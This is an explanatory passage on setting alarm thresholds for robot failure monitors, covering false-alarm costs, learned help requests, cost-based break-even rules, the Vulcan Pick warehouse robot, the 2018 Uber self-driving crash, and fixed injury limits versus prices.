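A budget controls how often the operator hears an alarm but doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. If the robots start to fail twice as often and the designer keeps adjusting the threshold to allow six alarms an hour, the monitor will miss most of the additional failures. If the robots almost stop failing, the monitor will still raise six alarms an hour, and almost all of them will be false. The designer therefore has to check the miss rate separately. When the number of alarms rises, the designer should leave the threshold alone until somebody has found out why.

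### Fewer and more useful requests

A better score can reduce the number of alarms without missing failures. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of alert on a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. The first used fixed limits and called the operator if the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The second came from a policy trained on past runs to ask for help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

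Twenty people each supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions, one with each kind of alert and one without alerts. While supervising, they had to check the robot's identification of objects.

| | No alerts | Fixed limits | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
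| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The second row differs from precision because an alert also counts as unsuccessful if the operator ignored it or gave poor help. People's trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the sessions, although their workload did.

Even the learned alerts came about ten times as often as the control-room guidance allows, but people still found the work easier than with no alerts, when they had to keep checking the robot themselves. Ten minutes is too short to show whether they would have tired of the alerts over a full shift.

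### Changing what the operator sees

Graded alarms show how likely a failure is instead of treating every threshold crossing alike. For example, suppose the example monitor keeps its normal threshold for an amber alarm and adds a higher one for a red alarm. If 60% of failed runs and 1% of successful runs cross the higher threshold, 1,000 runs with 20 failures would produce about 22 red alarms, of which 12 are right, and 94 amber alarms, of which 6 are right. An operator can then attend to the red alarms first.

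People haven't reliably benefited from this extra information. Wickens and Colcombe tried a three-level alert in both experiments and found no general improvement. In the first, tracking was slightly worse than with a simple alert. McCarley (2020) tested an accurate aid that showed how certain it was of each judgement, and people still made poor use of it. An earlier study described by Schuler found that four levels helped, but only when the other task was difficult, and the study had only six participants. Graded alerts may be more useful for deciding what the robot does, such as pausing briefly on amber and calling a person on red.

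Showing operators the evidence behind an alarm has more support. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, also summarised by Schuler, people ran a simulated chemical plant with alarm systems whose alarms were right between 10% and 90% of the time. Many people ignored nearly all the alarms from the least precise systems when they had no way to check them. They ignored far fewer when they could look up whether an alarm was right, even if checking took more effort, but began to ignore alarms again when another task they were doing became more demanding.

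The evidence also has to be easy to interpret. The students in the gauge experiment could always see the gauge, but false alarms still slowed them down because each check required mental arithmetic. A robot operator could instead see a few seconds of video from before the alarm, next to an image of the same step in a successful run. If each check took 10 seconds, 30 false alarms an hour would take up 5 minutes instead of 30 minutes.

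An automatic second check can remove many false alarms before anyone sees them. In the example with two colours, suppose the robot pauses on each amber alarm while a slower model examines the video, and this model forwards 5 of the 6 real failures and 10% of the false alarms to the operator. The operator would then get about 36 alarms per 1,000 runs instead of 116, and nearly half would be right. However, the system would miss one more failure and the robot would make 94 short pauses. These figures depend on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If both use the same badly placed camera, the second model may approve the false alarms it was meant to remove.

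## Choosing the threshold by the costs of misses and needless stops

The right number of false alarms depends on the robot's job. Römer and colleagues point out that a misplaced object in a warehouse is often harmless, while a person has to check every false alarm. In surgery or shared assembly work, an earlier warning may be worth many more false alarms.

### What each error costs

A missed failure can break the object or the robot, or injure someone. Some of the harm may come later, for example if the robot packs the wrong item or reports that it has finished a job it hasn't. A needless stop wastes working time, perhaps requires an operator's visit, and sometimes makes the robot release a good grasp and repeat it.

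The cost of a miss should include only the loss that a timely alarm would have prevented. Let F be the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss avoided by stopping a run that would have failed, minus the cost of the stop. If a failure costs €60, a stop prevents it 80% of the time, and the stop costs €1, then L = 0.8 × 60 − 1 = €47.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used their replayed simulations to measure how often a failing run could still be rescued. They counted a point in a run as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least 50%. Of 66 failed runs by a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT, 14 had a recoverable point if the policy carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, put down anything it was holding and backed away. In the other 32 runs, an alarm could have saved time but probably wouldn't have prevented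 the failure.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the current run will fail. Continuing has an expected loss of pL, and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when pL > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + L)

If the loss from a missed failure, L, equals the loss from a needless stop, F, the monitor should raise an alarm when failure is more likely than success. If L is 50 times F, the break-even probability of failure is 1/51, or about 2%. A run with a 3% chance of failure should then set off the alarm, even though most such alarms would be false. On average, a hundred of these alarms would lose 97F in needless stops and avoid losses of 3 × 50F = 150F.

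L can also be smaller than F. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied robots that respond to an alarm by resetting and starting again, where stopping only saves the rest of an attempt that would fail. They counted a reset as equal to ten times the length of a typical successful run. With OpenVLA-OFT, stopping a failing run at its first step would save about 0.23 resets' worth of time, while a needless stop would waste about 1.24 resets' worth, including the new attempt. L is then 0.18F, so the robot should stop only if failure is at least 84% likely.

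About 14% of those runs failed, so even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%. A real monitor, which counted the time since the gripper last moved noticeably, detected 88% of failures, but on average more than halfway to the time limit. It needed a false-alarm rate below 1.0% to be better than having no alarm, and its actual rate was 7.25%.

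The researchers then chose thresholds to minimise cost. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on the test runs. These results come from simulations in which every failure was a time-out and nothing broke, so they provide little evidence about robots that can cause damage. Alarms were more useful when the policy was weaker. In one setting where 34% of runs failed, a monitor modelled on SAFE reduced the cost.

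The break-even rule compares only stopping now with never stopping. If the robot could still stop safely a second later, waiting for another image might be better than stopping at once.

### Expected cost per run

Most failure scores aren't probabilities, so a designer usually can't set the threshold directly at F/(F + L). The designer can instead measure the detection rate and false-alarm rate at several thresholds and compare their costs:

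expected cost per run = b(1 − TPR)L + (1 − b)·FPR·F

The first term is the cost of missed failures and the second is the cost of needless stops. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if the extra detections save more than the extra false alarms cost:

L/F > [(1 − b)/b] × (increase in FPR ÷ increase in TPR)

We can apply this to the published settings of FIPER, the monitor that combines an observation score with an action score. The table gives the cost of 1,000 runs at b = 2%, in units of F.

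| Setting | L = 5F | L = 20F | L = 100F | L = 500F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 100 | 400 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| AND, conformal band | 185 | 269 | 717 | 2,957 |
| AND, time-varying | 352 | 379 | 523 | 1,243 |
| OR, time-varying | 931 | 931 | 931 | 931 |

For example, the conformal band misses 28% of the 20 failures, or 5.6, and stops 16% of the 980 successful runs, or about 157. If L = 20F, the total is 5.6 × 20F + 157F = 269F.

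The next table shows which setting is cheapest for each range of L/F.

| Cheapest setting | b = 2% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Below 11 | Below 0.22 |
| AND, conformal band | 11 to 49 | 0.22 to 1 |
| AND, time-varying | 49 to 327 | 1 to 6.7 |
| OR, time-varying | Above 327 | Above 6.7 |

The last setting detected every failure but stopped 95% of successful runs, so using it is close to not using the robot at all. The AND rule with a constant threshold has the lowest cost only in a narrow range between the first two rows, from 10.8 to 11.3 at b = 2%. The OR rule's other two settings never have the lowest cost.

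The best threshold depends as much on the base rate of failure as on the costs. If a missed failure (L) costs 10 times as much as a needless stop (F), the expected cost is lowest when the robot never raises an alarm if 2% of runs fail, and when it stops nearly every run if half of them fail.

These boundaries are approximate because the published rates are averages over five tasks and ten values of α. At b = 2%, the time-varying AND setting starts to cost less than no alarm at L = 3.4F for pushing a chair, but only at about 28F for sorting blocks. Small errors in the rates also shift the boundaries, and raising that setting's average detection rate from 91% to 92% moves the last one from 327 to 368.

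The comparison also assumes that every detection is equally useful, but the conformal band raised its alarms later than the time-varying threshold did. If the delay made the band's detections worth 20% less, the time-varying threshold would become cheaper than the band at L = 28F instead of 49F.

### Where α = 10% comes from

Setting α to 10% or 5% is a convention that makes studies easier to compare, not something the formula requires. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over several values of α because they found no best one. A stricter α lowered the detection rate and raised the true negative rate by similar amounts, so the average of the two barely changed.

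That average is balanced accuracy, which implicitly sets L/F to (1 − b)/b. When b = 2%, this ratio is 49. At that ratio, the conformal band and the time-varying threshold have the same expected loss, which matches their equal balanced accuracy of 78%. A designer whose L is 10F or 200F would prefer one to the other.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of uncertainty score. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) tested a system that acted only when it was confident enough. On a collection of first-person videos, acting on only the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Switching to a different uncertainty score changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

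### When operators ignore alarms

The formula assumes that somebody acts on every alarm. If operators trust alarms less as more of them are false, lowering the threshold also makes alarms less useful for the failures that the monitor already detected at the higher threshold.

We can compare two thresholds at b = 2% and L = 50F. The lower one gives the example monitor's usual 90% detection and 10% false alarms, and the higher one gives 70% and 1%. The robot pauses at each alarm, so a false alarm costs F even if the operator dismisses it without looking.

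| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 15.5% | 59% |
| Cost of 1,000 runs if operators act on every alarm | 198F | 310F |
| Share of alarms acted on (made-up figures) | 60% | 95% |
| Cost with those responses | 558F | 345F |

The lower threshold costs less if operators act on every alarm, but it costs more at the response rates in the table, because operators act on only 10.8 of the 18 failures it detects. If they act on 95% of alarms at the higher threshold, the lower one is worth using only if they act on at least 84% of its alarms. An automatic response doesn't depend on whether operators act on alarms, so the same monitor may need a lower threshold for slowing the robot than for calling a person.

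### When the costs are uncertain

A designer rarely knows L exactly, but a range may be enough. At b = 2%, the conformal band is the lowest-cost FIPER setting for any L/F between 15 and 40.

If L could be anywhere from 30F to 100F, the range includes the boundary at 49F. The time-varying threshold would then waste at most 72F per 1,000 runs, if L turned out to be 30F, while the band could waste up to 194F, if L turned out to be 100F. The time-varying threshold is the safer choice unless the designer has reason to expect a value near the bottom of the range. The check should also account for uncertainty in b, because a trial with 4 failures in 200 runs is consistent with values from 0.5% to 5%, which put the boundary anywhere from 199F down to 19F.

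*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) tested its conclusions under several assumed cost ratios by comparing a standard predictor with one trained to give more weight to more serious events. The cost-sensitive predictor caught more of the serious events even with the mildest ratio, 1:2:5.

When failures vary in severity, L is their average cost, which can be much higher than the cost of a typical failure. Suppose that 99 failures in 100 cost 10F and the other costs 5,000F. The one expensive failure raises the average to about 60F, which changes the cheapest FIPER setting at b = 2% from no alarm to the time-varying threshold. A designer who estimates L from 20 recorded failures may well have no expensive failure in the sample.

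### Vulcan Pick

Refusing a task before it starts can be less disruptive than interrupting it. In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues describe an Amazon robot that takes ordered items from densely packed fabric shelves. Mobile robots bring the shelves to it, and elastic bands hold the items in place.

Before assigning a pick to the robot, an eligibility check examines photographs of the shelf taken elsewhere in the warehouse. It accepts an item only if the system can meet four conditions:

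1. It can identify the item.
2. No other item is blocking it.
3. The item has enough room to clear the lip of the bin and the metal frame.
4. The item has a surface that the suction tool can probably hold.

Other picks go to people at manual stations. The robot failed to find a workable plan for more than 60% of picks without the check and for fewer than 20% with it.

The system worked in an active warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025 and processed more than 12,000 requests. Detailed counts cover the last three months:

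| | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests assigned to the robot | 6,561 |
| Refused at the station because the robot found no good plan | 1,270 |
| Extractions attempted | 5,157 |
| Extractions that succeeded | 4,690 |

The success rate was 91% of attempts, or 71% of assigned requests. The remaining 134 requests ended with a system fault or a failure to open the bands.

A refusal at the station is more disruptive than one made from the photographs, because the shelf has already travelled to the robot and now has to go to a manual station, which can add to congestion. F is therefore lower for the early photograph check, which justifies refusing picks with a smaller chance of failure. The published results don't include how many rejected items the robot could have picked, so the early check's false-alarm rate is unknown.

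The failures also had very different costs:

| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| The target stayed in the bin | 308 |
| The robot pulled out more than one item | 121 |
| An item fell outside the conveyor | 20 |
| The robot took the wrong item | 16 |
| The robot damaged an item | 7 |

These add up to 472, five more than the number of failed attempts, perhaps because some attempts had two defects. After a failure of the first type, a person at a manual station picks the item, as if the robot had refused the job. L is therefore close to zero for about two thirds of the failures. The other 164 affected about 3% of attempts, and an alarm for these would be worth much more than one for failures in general.

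Vulcan Pick also tracks the items on camera during a pick. If a neighbouring item starts to move with the target, the robot pauses, puts both back and tries again. It also replans if the suction fails. These corrections raised the success rate from 86% to 91%, or 243 more successful picks. A false alarm here causes only a short pause, so the robot can reasonably react to weak evidence.

### The Uber test car

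On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software was designed to delay emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing its path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

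Avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than the software allowed. In such emergencies, a feature called action suppression delayed the system's response for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

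After the delay, the system would apply its maximum allowed braking only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The delay was one of several causes. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response could be technically reasonable in a system under development, since false alarms were expected. But it concluded that Uber had increased the risk by choosing not to have the car brake when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, rarely checked what its operators were doing, and cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

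A delay reduces needless braking, but it also reduces L in the cost rule because braking later prevents less harm. Relying on an operator makes L seem even smaller. If the operator would prevent 95% of collisions, the automatic brake has to prevent only the remaining 5%, which justifies a higher threshold, but this reasoning fails if the operator isn't watching. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

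After the crash, Uber gradually removed action suppression, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash and put a second operator back in each car.

### A threshold for each response

A false alert to an operator does much less harm than needless hard braking, so the two responses should have different thresholds. The table uses made-up costs, with a failure costing 100 if the robot does nothing. For simplicity, it includes the cost of each response whether or not the run would have failed.

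| Response | Cost of responding | Share of loss prevented | Cheapest when the chance of failure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0% | Below 0.7% |
| Slow down | 0.2 | 30% | 0.7% to 2.7% |
| Retry the grasp | 1 | 60% | 2.7% to 10% |
| Ask a person | 4 | 90% | 10% to 60% |
| Stop and reset | 10 | 100% | Above 60% |

At a 5% chance of failure, for example, continuing has an expected cost of 5 and stopping costs 10. Retrying costs 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3, the lowest of the five responses. If the robot could only continue or stop, it would continue and accept the full 5% risk.

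Each boundary should be calibrated separately, and the robot shouldn't repeat a minor response indefinitely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, since each one adds wear, delay and contact with the object. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes reporting how often the robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot can avoid collisions by stopping all the time.

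The cost of asking a person can change whether a robot should ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies a robot that has already failed and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask someone what went wrong. In the paper's example, a correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time.

The robot should ask a question when its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for asking is 1, that threshold rises to 82%. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask. Pathak and Krishna found that the vision-language models they tested did not change how often they asked when the penalty changed. They therefore recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties instead of the model's own confidence.

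### When stopping is dangerous

On some robots, stopping can do damage as well as take up time and attention. *Physical AI* notes that cutting power may release a load or make the robot unstable. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats cutting its power as a hazard in itself.

A dangerous stop raises F and lowers L. If the robot is about to drop a €15 part and a sudden stop would cause €20 of damage, L is negative. The robot shouldn't stop even if failure is certain, so the designer needs a response other than stopping.

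Standing still isn't always a safe choice. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared ways for a robot to respond when it was about to enter a hazardous position. Holding still instead of retreating reduced task success by 28 to 30 percentage points and did not measurably reduce hazards.

Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on when it stops. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) estimates whether the robot can still come to a stable stand, and switches to a controlled fall if it can't. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) also learns which states allow a safe stop, and aims to keep the robot in them so that an emergency stop is always available.

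*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) uses two thresholds for humanoid acrobatics. The robot completes the manoeuvre if that still looks feasible. If not, it gives up the manoeuvre but tries to stay upright, and if that looks infeasible too, it falls in a way that limits the damage. It can't return to a less drastic response during the same manoeuvre, so a false alarm can make it give up a manoeuvre it could have completed, or fall when it could have stayed upright.

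### Limits and prices for injuries

The cost formula assigns a cost to every outcome, including injuries, so enough saved working time can justify hurting someone. Many people would reject that, especially because the owner gains the time while a worker bears the risk. They would set a fixed limit on injuries and use costs only to choose among the thresholds that meet it.

Machine safety standards already set fixed limits. The emergency stops of conventional industrial robots can be certified to levels called PLe and SIL 3, which allow the stop function less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of operation. The required level depends on the hazard, and a manufacturer can't lower it to speed up production.

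A limit on injuries implies a limit on the miss rate. Suppose 2% of runs fail, one in 1,000 missed failures injures someone, and the limit is one injury per million runs. Without an alarm there would be 20 injuries per million runs, so the monitor may miss at most 5% of failures.

Of FIPER's six settings, only the OR rule with the conformal band or the time-varying threshold detects that many failures. The band stops fewer successful runs than the threshold, but it still stops 82% of them. A robot that needs such a setting to be safe needs another form of protection, such as a guard, a lower speed or a limit on force.

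Defenders of prices can reply that any limit above zero still implies a price. Moving from the time-varying AND setting to the OR rule with the band adds about 461 needless stops per 1,000 runs and catches 1.4 more failures. That is 329 needless stops for each extra failure caught, or about 329,000 for each injury avoided. If a needless stop costs €1, the limit implies spending €329,000 to prevent one injury. The owner might prevent more injuries by spending that money on guards.

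This argument justifies calculating the implied price, but there is still a case for a limit. The chance that a missed failure injures someone is usually a guess, and a designer who wants fewer interruptions can easily guess low. For injuries, it is safer to fix the limit before comparing costs, then use the formula only to choose among the settings that meet it.
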